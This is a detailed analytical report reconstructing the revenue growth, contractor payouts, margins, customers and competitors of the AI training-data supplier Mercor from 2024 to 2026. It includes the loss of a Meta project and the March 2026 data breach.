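In a hypothetical contract, a lab orders 5,000 tasks, and each takes 10 hours of expert time, including review, at $75 an hour. Mercor pays the experts $3.75 million. If their pay is two thirds of the price, the lab pays about $5.6 million, or $1,125 a task. A $2 billion run rate would equal about 356 such contracts a year.

A $2 billion run rate equals about 30 such projects a month, or 150,000 tasks, which would require 1.5 million hours of work. If the 30,000 contractors that Sacra counts as active in a week shared that work equally, each would work 50 hours a month, or between 11 and 12 hours a week. This is believable for people who mostly have other jobs, so the reported revenue and workforce are at least consistent.

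The price per task is also close to what buyers reportedly pay elsewhere. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an investigation of the Chinese data market, quotes industry sources who put a record of a complete piece of office work at around 10,000 yuan (nearly $1,500). Simpler records of what users do in an app cost 1,000 to 3,000 yuan.

Revenue depends heavily on who does the work. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertised $400 an hour for attorneys. If all 5,000 tasks needed lawyers at that rate, the same project would cost the lab $30 million, and fewer than six such projects would produce a month's revenue at the $2 billion run rate. As models learn to do routine tasks, labs need more senior people and longer tasks, so Mercor's revenue can rise even if the number of tasks does not.

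Mercor can also sell some data more than once. Its *Off-the-shelf data* page describes a catalog of more than 50,000 finished tasks that labs can license immediately. Selling the same tasks again brings in revenue with little further pay for experts. Mercor does not publish how much it earns this way.

### What the labs spend

No lab publishes its budget for human data. *Feeding the machine* gives the broadest figure, a rough estimate from investors and industry insiders that labs would spend more than $10 billion in 2025, with about five companies accounting for the vast majority. The Information reported that Mercor's revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026 was 70% more than it earned in all of 2025. That would put its 2025 revenue at about $360 million, less than 4% of the estimated total. Scale AI took in more than $1.4 billion in 2024, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.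 Mercor could therefore have grown several times over by winning business from other suppliers, even if total spending had stayed the same.

Spending on environments was rising too. Epoch AI, a research institute, cites a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Anthropic has not published what it spent.

In November 2026, Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese labs were spending about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. That figure covers data work in general, with no separate estimate for environments.

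These amounts are large for a supplier but small compared with what a lab spends on computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That is about ten times what it had discussed spending on environments in a year. If better tasks made that quarter's computing 1% more productive, the gain would be worth about $100 million, enough to pay for about 18 of the example projects.

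Buyers have become more careful, at least in China. 硅星人 reports that labs there now calculate the return on what they buy and run training experiments with and without a supplier's data. Some have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be messy.

### Why labs buy from outside

The example project needs 50,000 hours of work. To finish it in a month with its own staff, a lab would have to hire about 310 full-time experts and then find other work for them, because the next project might need cardiologists. When a lab uses contractors, they bear the risk that the work will end. Katya, for example, lost her income within days when the client's plans changed.

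Creating an environment to train a model to use a computer can involve rebuilding existing websites. SemiAnalysis describes this as rote software engineering that is slow for the labs to do themselves. A lab's researchers are expensive and have better uses for their time.

Labs can also produce training data themselves. *The data industry is still immature*, a set of personal notes and so a fairly weak source, describes Chinese labs that usually prefer to build their own environments because they find the data on sale poor. ByteDance and Alibaba have their own annotation teams to help. American labs could do more of this work in-house if Mercor's quality slipped or its prices rose too far.

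Firms that produce expert work have reasons not to sell it directly to labs. A bank has thousands of financial models on file, and a law firm has decades of memos, but much of this material contains clients' secrets, which the firms have a duty to protect. A firm that sold it would also be helping to build a product that could do its own work for less. Some companies are still tempted to sell. According to 硅星人, the founder of a profitable app asked a friend at the Chinese lab DeepSeek for advice and was told to give up on products and sell his data.

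Real work files are often confidential, so Mercor hires people who know what such files look like. A former investment banker cannot hand over a client's merger model, but can build a realistic one for an invented company. Of the 33 worlds in APEX-Agents, 22 are entirely about invented companies and people, and another nine put real companies in made-up situations.

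## From $500 million to $1 billion, September 2025 to February 2026

Mercor most likely passed a $1 billion run rate in February 2026, about five months after it reached $500 million. Foody's statements point to that month. A person familiar with the company told Forbes that it happened in September 2025, which would mean that Mercor doubled its run rate within weeks of announcing $500 million.

In a July 2026 post on X, Foody wrote that Mercor had reached a $2 billion run rate, double its level four months earlier, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. Other reports date the $2 billion to June, so Mercor would have reached $1 billion in February, or in March if Foody was counting back from the day of the post. Brazeal and Shimozawa wrote in May 2026 that Mercor had crossed $1 billion "earlier this year", which rules out 2025 but doesn't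 specify the month.

The September date appears in Forbes' *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026), published in April. Forbes also reported that the run rate amounted to $83.3 million in monthly revenue. This is one twelfth of $1 billion, so Forbes may have calculated it from the run rate rather than taken it from Mercor's accounts.

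Other figures from that September are much lower. On September 9, TechCrunch's *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate* quoted a source as saying the company was "approaching" $450 million, and in the middle of the month Foody was announcing $500 million. At $500 million a year, Mercor would have taken in about $21 million in the first half of September. To finish the month with $83.3 million, it would have needed another $62 million in the second half, a pace of $1.5 billion a year. Foody had good reason to mention such growth, since he was about to close a funding round.

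### The October funding round and the payouts

On October 27, 2025, Mercor announced that Felicis had led a $350 million investment in the company at a valuation of $10 billion, five times the February valuation (Foody, 2025, *Unlocking human potential in the AI economy*). Benchmark, General Catalyst and Robinhood Ventures also took part. Mercor was paying its experts more than $1.5 million a day at the time, according to TBPN Digest's *Mercor raises $350M Series C at $10B valuation* (2025).

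That payout of $1.5 million a day, or about $548 million a year, can be used to estimate revenue. If pay was Mercor's only direct cost, the 27% gross margin reported for 2025 means that customers were paying about $750 million a year. A Substack essay, *Mercor: Enduring AI Infrastructure or Cycle-Driven Winner?*, assumes that Mercor kept 35% and arrives at about $840 million. Both estimates put the October run rate well above $500 million but below $1 billion.

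Mercor probably meant all seven days of the week, since Brazeal and Shimozawa give the later payouts as both over $2 million a day and over $14 million a week. If Mercor meant working days only, the estimate would drop to between $530 million and $600 million.

Their figures also fit the billion-dollar milestone. Contractor pay of $14 million a week is $728 million a year, and at a 27% margin customers would be paying almost exactly $1 billion. In October 2025 Mercor was paying contractors a quarter less per week. Mercor now says it pays contractors $4 million a day, which at the 33% margin of spring 2026 implies about $2.2 billion a year from customers, close to the $2 billion run rate it reported.

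The payouts also suggest that the October valuation was a lower multiple of revenue than the 22 times based on Contrary Research's $450 million figure. At a run rate of $800 million, the valuation was 12.5 times gross revenue and about 46 times what Mercor kept after direct costs.

Mercor was already profitable, but growth increased its need for cash because it pays contractors every week and bills the labs afterwards. If the labs took 30 days to pay, Mercor would have had about $45 million tied up in wages at October's rate, and twice that once payouts doubled. Brazeal and Shimozawa list the end of "overdraft risk" among their team's improvements since October, so the timing of payments had evidently been a worry.

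### Revenue for the whole of 2025

As a separate check, the half-year figures in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* imply that Mercor's total revenue for 2025 was about $361 million.

Mercor can't have reached a $1 billion run rate in September and stayed there. That rate is $83.3 million a month, which would come to $333 million from September to December. Only $28 million of the year's revenue would be left for the first eight months, but the run rate had reached $100 million by March, and revenue for the first half was probably about $60 million.

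The run rate could have reached $1 billion and fallen back. The table below shows what the last quarter would have looked like in each case. The July and August amounts are estimates that assume steady growth of 31% a month, the average rate between March and September.

| Part of 2025 | If September ran at $500 million a year | If September ran at $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| January to June | $60 million | $60 million |
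| July and August | $56 million | $56 million |
| September | $42 million | $83 million |
| October to December (the remainder of $361 million) | $203 million | $162 million |
| Average run rate, October to December | about $810 million | about $650 million |

With a run rate of $500 million in September, the average for the last quarter is about $810 million, within the range implied by the October payouts. Sacra's estimate of $760 million for the end of the year is also close, but Sacra does not publish its calculations and may have started from the same payouts.

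A $1 billion run rate in September is hard to reconcile with the other figures. October's payouts imply a run rate of at least $750 million, so November and December would have had to average a run rate of about $600 million to keep the year's total at $361 million. Mercor's run rate would have doubled in September, fallen 40% by the end of the year, and returned to $1 billion by February.

A shorter burst is easier to believe. Mercor claims in its recruiting text on Wellfound that it grew 19% a week in September, a rate that doubles revenue in four weeks. If Mercor began the month at a $450 million run rate, it would have reached about $900 million by the last week, although revenue for September as a whole would have annualized to only about $650 million. Someone who multiplied the last week's revenue by 52 could have said in good faith that Mercor was near $1 billion. The weekly growth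 figures are probably too high as averages, but this explanation requires only one very busy week.

Mercor's record-keeping could also explain the early date. Brazeal and Shimozawa describe project leads who recorded finished tasks in spreadsheets outside the company's system, and accountants who had to check payments by hand before every billing cycle. If Mercor sent overdue bills for summer work in September, that month's invoices would have been much larger than the value of that month's work. No source confirms this, and Forbes' source may have misremembered the month.

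Spending controls were also loose. Former employees told Forbes that a manager on the Anthropic account had sent his brother and father hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. Colleagues discovered that on several projects Mercor had been paying contractors more than it billed Anthropic, one of its most important customers, and someone reported the manager in late December. Mercor says it recovered the money, which was less than a day's payouts and too little to meaningfully affect the revenue estimates.

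If the run rate reached $1 billion in February, it grew by an average of 15% a month from mid-September, about half the pace of the previous six months. It rose by at least $250 million by late October, barely grew for the rest of the year, and then rose by about a third in January and February.

### Musen

The pause at the end of 2025 coincided with the loss of a large project for Meta, codenamed Musen. Contractors reviewed video and audio from Reels, the short-video service on Facebook and Instagram, to train AI to identify people and products, according to a Forbes video. Some ranked the output of different models. Musen had more than 5,000 contractors at its peak, according to two people who worked on it, cited in Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. Mercor paid the contractors $21 an hour.

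In October, managers told contractors to expect work until at least December. According to *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025), Mercor told them on November 11 that Musen was ending because of "project scope changes". (The Forbes video puts the email on a Wednesday, but November 11 was a Tuesday.) Contractors were locked out of Slack, where the project's group had once had over 5,000 members. Within hours, Mercor offered them places on a similar project, Nova, at $16 an hour.

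That was a 24% pay cut. A contractor who accepted it told Business Insider that the tasks had not changed, and that many had wanted to boycott Nova but could not afford to. Others complained that Mercor had repeatedly paused Musen and cut the hours it had promised. Three workers called $16 an hour particularly low for Mercor, where some contractors had earned up to $60 an hour on earlier projects.

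Heidi Hagberg, Mercor's head of communications, called the claims "inaccurate" but would not say which ones. Foody said the job descriptions and onboarding materials had made clear that the work was temporary. In its email to contractors, Mercor presented Nova as steadier work with a higher limit on weekly hours. A contractor who worked 20 hours a week on Musen would have needed just over 26 on Nova to earn the same. Meta declined to comment.

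Neither company has disclosed what Meta paid for Musen or how many hours the contractors worked. The table gives rough estimates for 5,000 people at $21 an hour, assuming Mercor earned its average 2025 margin of 27% on the project.

| Hours per contractor each week | Contractors' pay each week | Musen's share of the run rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.5 million | $37 million |
| 10 | $1.05 million | $75 million |
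| 20 | $2.1 million | $150 million |
| 40 | $4.2 million | $299 million |

Even at ten hours a week, losing Musen would have cut an $800 million run rate by about 9%. According to TBPN Digest, most of Mercor's revenue in October came from roughly a dozen large labs, so an average lab would have brought in about $67 million a year. Musen, a single project for one customer, may have brought in more than that. Meta stopped all its work with Mercor the following spring.

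Musen also shows how busy weeks could inflate the run rate. By November it had been going for several months, with frequent pauses and restarts, so it was probably running in September. If most of its 5,000 contractors worked long hours in the same week, that week's revenue would have jumped. But even full-time work would have added only about $300 million to the annualized figure, less than the $500 million Mercor needed to reach $1 billion.

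The effect of Nova on revenue depends on how much Meta paid Mercor per hour, which nobody has published. At Mercor's average margin, Meta would have been paying about $29 for each hour that earned a contractor $21. If Meta negotiated the same 24% reduction that contractors took, Mercor's revenue per hour also fell 24%. If Meta kept paying $29, Mercor's revenue per hour stayed the same and its margin on the work rose from 27% to 44%.

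The $21 wage is hard to reconcile with Mercor's image as a supplier of highly paid experts. Foody had said in a September podcast that the company's average pay was $95 an hour, compared with about $30 at Scale and Surge AI, another large supplier. Musen's workers earned less than the figure he gave for his rivals, and they made up as much as a sixth of the 30,000 contractors Mercor said it managed.

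Mercor's figure for average hourly pay may also be misleading. At $85 an hour, the lower average that Contrary Research gives, October's payouts would have covered about 124,000 hours of work a week. If 5,000 people had each spent 20 hours a week on Musen, they would have accounted for 100,000 of those hours, and everyone else would have had to average more than $350 an hour to account for the remaining payouts. Either most people on Musen worked only a few hours a week, or Mercor's average is not weighted by hours worked. An average across job listings, for example, would count a project for ten surgeons as heavily as Musen.

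Other companies were cutting back on generalist work at the same time. Business Insider reported that Scale had dismissed a team of generalist contractors in October and xAI had cut more than 500 data labelers in September to concentrate on better-paid specialists. Nova's lower rate fits that pattern, since people who can review Reels clips are much easier to find than people who can review merger agreements.

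### Competitors were growing too

Mercor's growth was partly a matter of timing, because most of the large data suppliers were growing. Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, started selling AI training work in 2025. The Information separately reported, citing two people familiar with Handshake's finances, that its gross run rate for that work was $550 million in January 2026 and nearly $1 billion some months later, up from between $5 million and $10 million a year before. micro1, a smaller company in much the same business as Mercor, reportedly grew from $7 million to $100 million during 2025 and later reached $200 million.

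The older suppliers were still larger. According to the Substack essay, Surge passed $1 billion in revenue in the middle of 2025 without outside investment, and Scale was on course for $2 billion by the end of the year, even after losing customers over Meta's investment. These figures are second-hand, and the two companies may not both count revenue the way Mercor does. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) gives valuations of $25 billion for Surge and $2.2 billion for Turing. Turing's revenue for these months is not public.

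| Supplier | Earlier figure | Later figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $35 million (end of 2024) | $760 million (end of 2025) | Sacra |
| Handshake (AI work only) | $5–10 million (2025) | $550 million (January 2026) | The Information |
| micro1 | $7 million (start of 2025) | $100 million (end of 2025) | Press reports |
| Surge AI | Not available | Over $1 billion (mid-2025) | Substack essay |
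| Scale AI | $1.4 billion (total for 2024) | $2 billion (end of 2025) | SemiAnalysis; Substack essay |

The labs were clearly spending more, not just moving business to Mercor from other suppliers. The companies in the table added about $2 billion in revenue between them. Appen, an Australian company that built its business on cheap, simple labeling, was shrinking, but it was too small for its lost business to explain much of that growth. It was heading for revenue of about $155 million in 2025 after four years of decline. Google, which had provided about 30% of Appen's revenue, left in early 2024.

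Mercor still grew much faster than the established companies. Its run rate at the end of 2024 was about 2.5% of Scale's revenue for that year, and a year later it was 38% of Scale's reported run rate. But it lost share to two other new suppliers, micro1 and Handshake. Mercor had more than four fifths of the three companies' combined run rate at the end of 2024, because the other two had hardly started, and a little over half by January 2026. Handshake's run rate had grown by about $540 million since the middle of 2025, roughly as much as Mercor's.

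According to the Substack essay, labs buy from several suppliers at once, and experts sign up with several too. This is why Handshake could catch up so quickly. It also started with a network of 18 million students and alumni, so it did not have to find its experts from scratch.

By February 2026 these companies were all recruiting from the same professions, and the best-paid contractors were earning $1,000 an hour, according to Advisor Perspectives. Most earned far less. According to Business Insider, Mercor said in October 2025 that it managed more than 30,000 contractors. At the reported margin, contractor pay that year came to about $264 million, or $8,800 each if split equally among 30,000 people. The work was probably a side job for most of them, so they could easily leave for a rival that paid more.

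A bidding war for experts would quickly reduce Mercor's margin. At its 2025 margin, Mercor billed about $116 for an hour of expert work that cost it $85. If it had to pay $95 and could not raise its price, its margin would fall from 27% to 18%. The margin instead widened to 33% by the second quarter of 2026, so competition for experts had not yet raised Mercor's costs faster than its prices.

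## From $1 billion to $2 billion, February to June 2026

Mercor's run rate doubled from about $1 billion in February 2026 to $2 billion in June. During those months, hackers stole a large amount of the company's data and Meta stopped buying from it. Mercor's half-year revenue and its payments to contractors both indicate that the run rate probably stayed near $1 billion until April, then climbed steeply in May and June.

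### The March breach

In March, attackers planted malicious code in an update to LiteLLM, a free software library that many companies use to build AI tools. In this kind of attack, known as a supply-chain attack, victims install the malicious code themselves as part of a program they trust. Mercor confirmed that it was affected, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). Outlook Business dates Mercor's breach to late March.

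Lazarus estimated the theft at four terabytes. The stolen data included contractors' Social Security numbers, passport scans, recorded interviews and facial biometrics. The hackers also took internal records that revealed how Anthropic labels safety data and how Meta builds its reinforcement learning systems. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed responsibility and offered the data for sale on Telegram.

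The records about the labs were the bigger threat to Mercor's revenue. Google and other customers had pulled back from Scale in 2025 because Meta could learn from their orders what they were working on. Now a lab that bought from Mercor had to consider that any rival might get similar information.

Contractors filed at least seven class actions within weeks of the breach, according to *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling* (Bindley, 2026). *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that one of the suits covers more than 40,000 people.

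Some of the complaints concern Mercor's ordinary business. Plaintiffs allege that it monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients, used recorded interviews to train AI models, and trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. Mercor told Bindley that it strongly disputed these "speculative claims". The last allegation could also trouble the labs, which may have trained their models on that material.

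### Meta stopped and the other labs stayed

In early April, WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026) reported, citing two sources, that Meta had indefinitely paused all its work with Mercor while it investigated the breach. A Meta spokesman later confirmed the pause to the Wall Street Journal. WIRED also reported that other major labs were reevaluating their work with Mercor.

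OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data, according to Benzinga's *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Major Breach*. OpenAI said the breach had not affected its users' data. The Next Web reported that Anthropic was also investigating. Anthropic declined to comment to Bindley. None of these reports names another lab that stopped buying.

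Meta had not resumed work by July 22, according to 茄子. Dina (2026) wrote that month in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach.

Mercor's statements are hard to reconcile with this. In May Brazeal and Shimozawa wrote that six of the "Mag 7" trusted the company. The Mag 7, or Magnificent Seven, are Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. In July Foody told Lazarus that all of them except Tesla were customers, which would include Meta, and that "every frontier lab" had expanded its relationship with Mercor since the breach. The simplest explanation is that Mercor was still counting a customer whose orders were on hold, and that Foody either didn't count Meta as a frontier lab or was exaggerating.

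The other labs had practical reasons to stay. Canceling a project would not bring back stolen records, and it would delay the training that needed the data. Mercor could also fix its security, whereas Scale could do little about Meta owning 49% of it. That stake gave Meta another large data supplier, which made it easier for Meta to leave Mercor.

Lazarus suggested that the labs may have had no other supplier that could handle this much work. That is probably an overstatement, because Scale and Surge had both been larger than Mercor in 2025 and Handshake was growing quickly. But a lab that switched suppliers mid-project would have to wait while the new one found and tested its own specialists.

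### How revenue grew without Meta

Neither company has published how much Meta was spending. If most of Mercor's revenue came from about a dozen labs, as it did in October 2025, an average lab would have accounted for up to 8% of that revenue. The table shows how much the other customers' spending had to grow for Mercor to reach $2 billion without Meta, using assumed values for Meta's share of revenue.

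| Meta's share of the $1 billion run rate | Run rate without Meta | Growth needed from other customers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $950 million | 111% |
| 10% | $900 million | 122% |
| 20% | $800 million | 150% |

Even if Mercor had kept Meta, its customers' total spending would have had to double. Losing Meta made the target harder to reach, but Mercor mainly needed to double its other customers' spending. If Meta accounted for 10% of the run rate, Mercor needed $1.1 billion of new annualized business. The earlier example project, with 5,000 contractors each working ten hours a week at average rates, would add about $330 million to the run rate, so Mercor needed the equivalent of three or four such projects.

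Mercor could also start on new orders quickly because contractors who had worked on Meta's projects were free to take others. Mercor pays them only for work done, so they bore much of the cost of the interruption.

The pause may have held revenue back for a while. If Meta had been spending $100 million a year, Mercor lost about $8 million a month starting in April, and its other customers had to spend roughly 11% more to make up the difference.

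### The sources for $2 billion

The Information reported the $2 billion run rate, citing a person with knowledge of Mercor's finances. The same person said the company was generating free cash, meaning it took in more than it spent on operations and investment. Foody gave the same run rate in his July post on X. According to 茄子's summary of The Information's later report, the figure is June's revenue, annualized.

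These accounts agree, but they probably all rely on Mercor's own financial records. Mercor was talking to investors about a new funding round by early July, which gave it a reason to publicize its best month.

The free cash is a little surprising for a company growing this fast, since Mercor pays contractors weekly and bills customers afterwards. If customers took 30 days to pay, Mercor would have had about $60 million tied up in wages when it was paying contractors $14 million a week, and about $110 million at the $26 million a week that a $2 billion run rate implies. Its margin could have covered the extra $50 million, or it could have got customers to pay sooner. At a third of revenue, the margin was probably between $120 million and $140 million in the second quarter, though staff and other overheads also had to come out of it.

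Accounts differ on when the doubling began. 茄子 says the pace had doubled since the start of the year, while *TeraWulf at the door*, from the newsletter This Week in Startups, compares it only with "earlier this same year". Foody's "four months" suggests a start in February or early March. Lazarus quotes Foody's four months but also writes that the run rate was $1 billion "last year", which may come from the doubtful September 2025 date in Forbes.

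The start of the year is probably too early a starting point for the doubling to $2 billion. Sacra estimates a run rate of $760 million at the end of December, and twice that is about $1.5 billion, the figure 20VC gave on June 1. A doubling since April is quite possible. Both dates would be right if Mercor passed $1 billion in February and was still close to it in April.

Foody also told Lazarus that Mercor had gone from $1 million to $2 billion in 24 months. He had earlier dated the $1 million to April 2024, which is 26 months before June 2026. The difference is minor, but it is another sign that Foody rounds his dates, so "four months" may not be exact either.

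### Reconstructing the months

Mercor's gross revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, according to financial documents that The Information saw. Hornstein wrote in a column for The Information that gross revenue had grown from $10 million two years earlier.

At a $2 billion run rate, Mercor brought in $167 million in June. That leaves $447 million for January to May, an average of about $89 million a month, or a run rate of $1.07 billion.

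If Mercor's run rate had grown steadily from $1 billion in February to $2 billion in June, it would have risen 19% a month. Revenue for the first half of the year would then have been between $670 million and $690 million, depending on whether January's run rate was closer to $760 million or $1 billion. That is $56 million to $76 million more than the documents show.

The claim could also mean that Mercor was at $1 billion at the end of February and reached $2 billion only at the end of June. In that case, June as a whole brought in less than $167 million, and steady growth gives a total of about $627 million, only 2% too high. The table compares these two paths with a third, in which most of the growth came in May and June. All monthly amounts are estimates, in millions of dollars.

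| Month | Steady growth, all of June at $2 billion | Steady growth, $2 billion at the end of June | Late rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 70 | 68 | 70 |
| February | 83 | 78 | 83 |
| March | 99 | 91 | 86 |
| April | 118 | 108 | 90 |
| May | 140 | 129 | 118 |
| June | 167 | 153 | 167 |
| Total | 677 | 627 | 614 |

Many other sets of numbers add up to $614 million, and the late rise is one that also fits the other dated figures. In this scenario, May revenue annualizes to about $1.4 billion, just below the $1.5 billion that 20VC reported on June 1. Revenue barely grows in March and April, when Mercor was dealing with the breach and Meta stopped its work with the company. It then rises by 31% in May and 41% in June, rates Mercor had reached before, but when it was much smaller.

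The half-year total can't be used to tell the late rise from steady growth to the end of June. The totals for the two paths differ by only $13 million, which a modest error in January's revenue would explain. The run rates differ more in the spring. On May 8, the run rate is almost $1.5 billion with steady growth and a little over $1.1 billion with the late rise.

### What Mercor paid its contractors

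Mercor published a payment figure that day. Brazeal and Shimozawa wrote that the company was paying out over $2 million a day, or over $14 million a week, to more than 30,000 weekly active contractors. That is about $467 per contractor a week, or five and a half hours of work at the average hourly rate of $85.

If contractors receive two thirds of revenue, paying them $14 million a week implies a gross run rate of about $1.1 billion. A run rate of $2 billion would require payments of nearly $26 million a week. Later figures show payments rising toward that level.

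| Date of the figure | Paid per day | Paid per week | Implied gross run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 8, 2026 | Over $2 million | $14 million | $1.1 billion |
| June 1, 2026 | More than $3 million | $21 million | $1.6 billion |
| July 2026 | About $4 million | $28 million | $2.2 billion |

The June figure comes from Foody's 20VC interview. The July figure appears on Mercor's website and in a New York Times report by Lora Kelley, which *Four Million Dollars a Day* (rawveg, 2026) relays. Foody's figure of $1.5 million a day dates from October 2025, and Mercor was paying out much more by July. This explains the difference better than rawveg's claim that the Times counted "more broadly".

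Growth in the weeks between the May payments and the June run rate can therefore explain most of the gap between them. If daily payments were about $2 million throughout April, rose evenly to $3 million during May and reached $4 million by the end of June, contractors received about $242 million in the quarter. The late rise implies $250 million, steady growth to the end of June implies $260 million, and steady growth with the run rate at $2 billion for all of June implies $283 million.

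The late rise is the closest match, but only by a small margin. Mercor describes nearly all these payments as "over" or "more than" a round number, so the true total is probably somewhat higher than $242 million. The May figure may also have been a few weeks old when the engineers published it. If so, payments could already have been nearer $3 million a day by May 8, and growth could have been steadier than it looks.

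In October 2025, Mercor said it managed more than 30,000 contractors. Brazeal and Shimozawa reported more than 30,000 active each week in May, and the Times also gave more than 30,000 in July. If the July number was up to date, average weekly pay per contractor had doubled since May to $933, so Mercor was giving people more hours or better-paid work. If Mercor had not updated the number, it could have doubled its payments by adding another 30,000 contractors at the old average pay.

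### Why revenue might have jumped

A few large projects could have produced most of the rise. 硅星人 describes a Mercor job listing for lawyers who could work in Chinese and English. The listing offered $70 to $80 an hour for at least 20 hours a week, on a project expected to last two months. A lawyer working 20 hours a week at $75 an hour would earn $1,500 a week, more than three times the May average.

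To go from $14 million to $26 million a week, Mercor would have needed about 8,000 people working on those terms. They would not all have had to be lawyers, since labs also pay for doctors, engineers and bankers. Meta's Musen project alone once had more than 5,000 people in its Slack group, according to contractors' accounts in Forbes, relayed by 硅星人. Two very large orders, or several ordinary ones that started in the same month, would have been enough. If they also lasted two months, Mercor would have had to replace them by August to keep its run rate.

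Licensing finished tasks from Mercor's catalog, which needs little new work from contractors, could also have added revenue. The gross margin gives a rough limit on how much revenue came from licensing.

If ordinary projects still earned the 27% margin of 2025 and catalog sales had no direct costs, about $31 million of catalog sales would lift the margin to the reported 33% on second-quarter revenue of $375 million, the total if the rise came late. If all of those sales fell in June, they added about $370 million to the run rate. The true amount is probably smaller, since Mercor may also have raised its prices or moved toward more profitable projects. Catalog sales could have been larger only if the margin on ordinary projects had fallen.

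The $2 billion may also be based on less than a month of revenue. If Mercor annualized its last week of June, when it was growing quickly, the figure could be correct for that week but too high for the month. 茄子's summary is evidence against this, because it describes a month's revenue being annualized, but the summary is a translation of a report on documents that are still private.

Even a full month's revenue depends on when Mercor's accountants record the work. Brazeal and Shimozawa wrote in May that the company was replacing editable payment records with a ledger that can only be added to. They warned that when billing, payments and revenue are mixed together in editable records, a finance team "can't close cleanly at period end". If Mercor recorded $10 million of May's work in June, the true June run rate would be $1.88 billion, but the half-year total of $614 million would not change.

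The July payments make a one-week spike less likely. Mercor was paying contractors $4 million a day, slightly more than a $2 billion run rate requires. Mercor's page is undated, but the Times published a similar figure in July, so the higher volume of work seems to have lasted beyond the end of June.

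## Which customers paid

AI labs paid for almost all of Mercor's growth. In the first half of 2026, companies that make foundation models provided about $559 million, or 91%, of its $614 million in gross revenue, according to financial documents that The Information saw.

The 91% covers every foundation model company that bought from Mercor, not just OpenAI and Anthropic, and no split by customer is public. Mercor told potential investors that its top customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with two newer labs: Reflection AI, which releases open models, and Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati co-founded.

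Mercor's business could be fairly safe or precarious, depending on how the 91% of revenue that came from labs was divided among them. If a dozen labs had spent equal amounts, each would have paid about $47 million in the half-year, or 8% of Mercor's revenue. If the three biggest had accounted for two thirds of the labs' spending, they would have paid an average of about $124 million each, or 20%. Nothing published so far rules out either case.

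Nvidia is also a customer. Mercor helps it develop its open-source AI models, according to a person who spoke to The Information (*Nvidia Discusses Funding Its AI Data Supplier Mercor*, August 2026). Nvidia's spending is not public, and it is unclear whether Mercor's documents count Nvidia as a foundation model company or as an ordinary business that trains models. Nvidia also became an investor in November, EconoTimes reported (*Mercor’s $20 Billion Valuation Lifts Each Founder’s Estimated Wealth to $4.2 Billion*, 2026).

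### Did ordinary businesses drive the growth?

Documents that surfaced in July make it very hard to believe that application developers and Fortune 500 companies drove Mercor's growth. That explanation had accompanied news of the $2 billion run rate two weeks earlier, at the start of the month. Growth from those customers would have been good news for investors because it would have made Mercor less dependent on the labs.

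Doubling the first half's revenue to compare it with a full year gives $1,228 million, which is $867 million more than the roughly $361 million Mercor took in during 2025. Customers other than AI labs supplied 9% of the doubled figure, or $111 million. Even if they had spent nothing in 2025, they would account for only 13% of the increase, so labs account for at least 87%. The labs' true share is probably higher, because Mercor had some non-lab customers in 2025, including companies that paid it to find permanent staff.

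This calculation averages over six months, but the $2 billion run rate describes only June, when the customer mix could have been different. The table below shows how different it could have been, using estimated revenue of $83 million for February and $167 million for June. In every row, the other customers supply $55 million over the half-year, but the amount that falls in June varies.

| Other customers' share of revenue, January to May | Their revenue in June | Their share of June's revenue | Their share of the growth from February to June |
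|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | $15 million | 9% | 9% |
| 5% | $33 million | 20% | 34% |
| 3% | $42 million | 25% | 47% |
| 0% | $55 million | 33% | 66% |

Businesses outside the labs could have supplied most of the growth only if they bought almost nothing until the end of May and then spent about $40 million or more in a single month. One big order could explain such a jump, but no source describes one. Even in the most extreme case, labs supplied a third of the growth.

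The July explanation would be true if someone at Mercor counted Google DeepMind's orders as Fortune 500 business. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are all Fortune 500 companies that train foundation models. In that case, investors couldn't tell from the explanation whether Mercor had found a new kind of customer. Application developers can also be hard to classify, because a company that sells a coding assistant may train the model behind it.

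Mercor also has ordinary corporate customers. According to 茄子, its fundraising materials list the asset manager Blue Owl, the bank Citi, and Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software. Mercor helps such companies test and train custom models. Corporate customers together brought in less than a tenth of its revenue in the first half of 2026, but Mercor forecasts that they will matter much more in later years.

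### How much Chinese labs buy

Mercor's most controversial customers are labs in China. Anna Tong of Forbes reported on August 5, 2026, that they supplied about 2% of Mercor's second-quarter revenue and that Mercor had hired an engagement manager for the region. Mercor declined to comment to Forbes. *The $500M Side Door*, an issue of the technology newsletter Roko's Basilisk, gives the fullest free account of Tong's article.

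If second-quarter revenue was about $375 million, as the late-rise estimate suggests, the 2% from Chinese labs was $7.5 million, or about $30 million a year. Mercor's run rate rose by about $1 billion between February and June, so Chinese labs would account for about 3% of that rise even if all their spending was new in that period.

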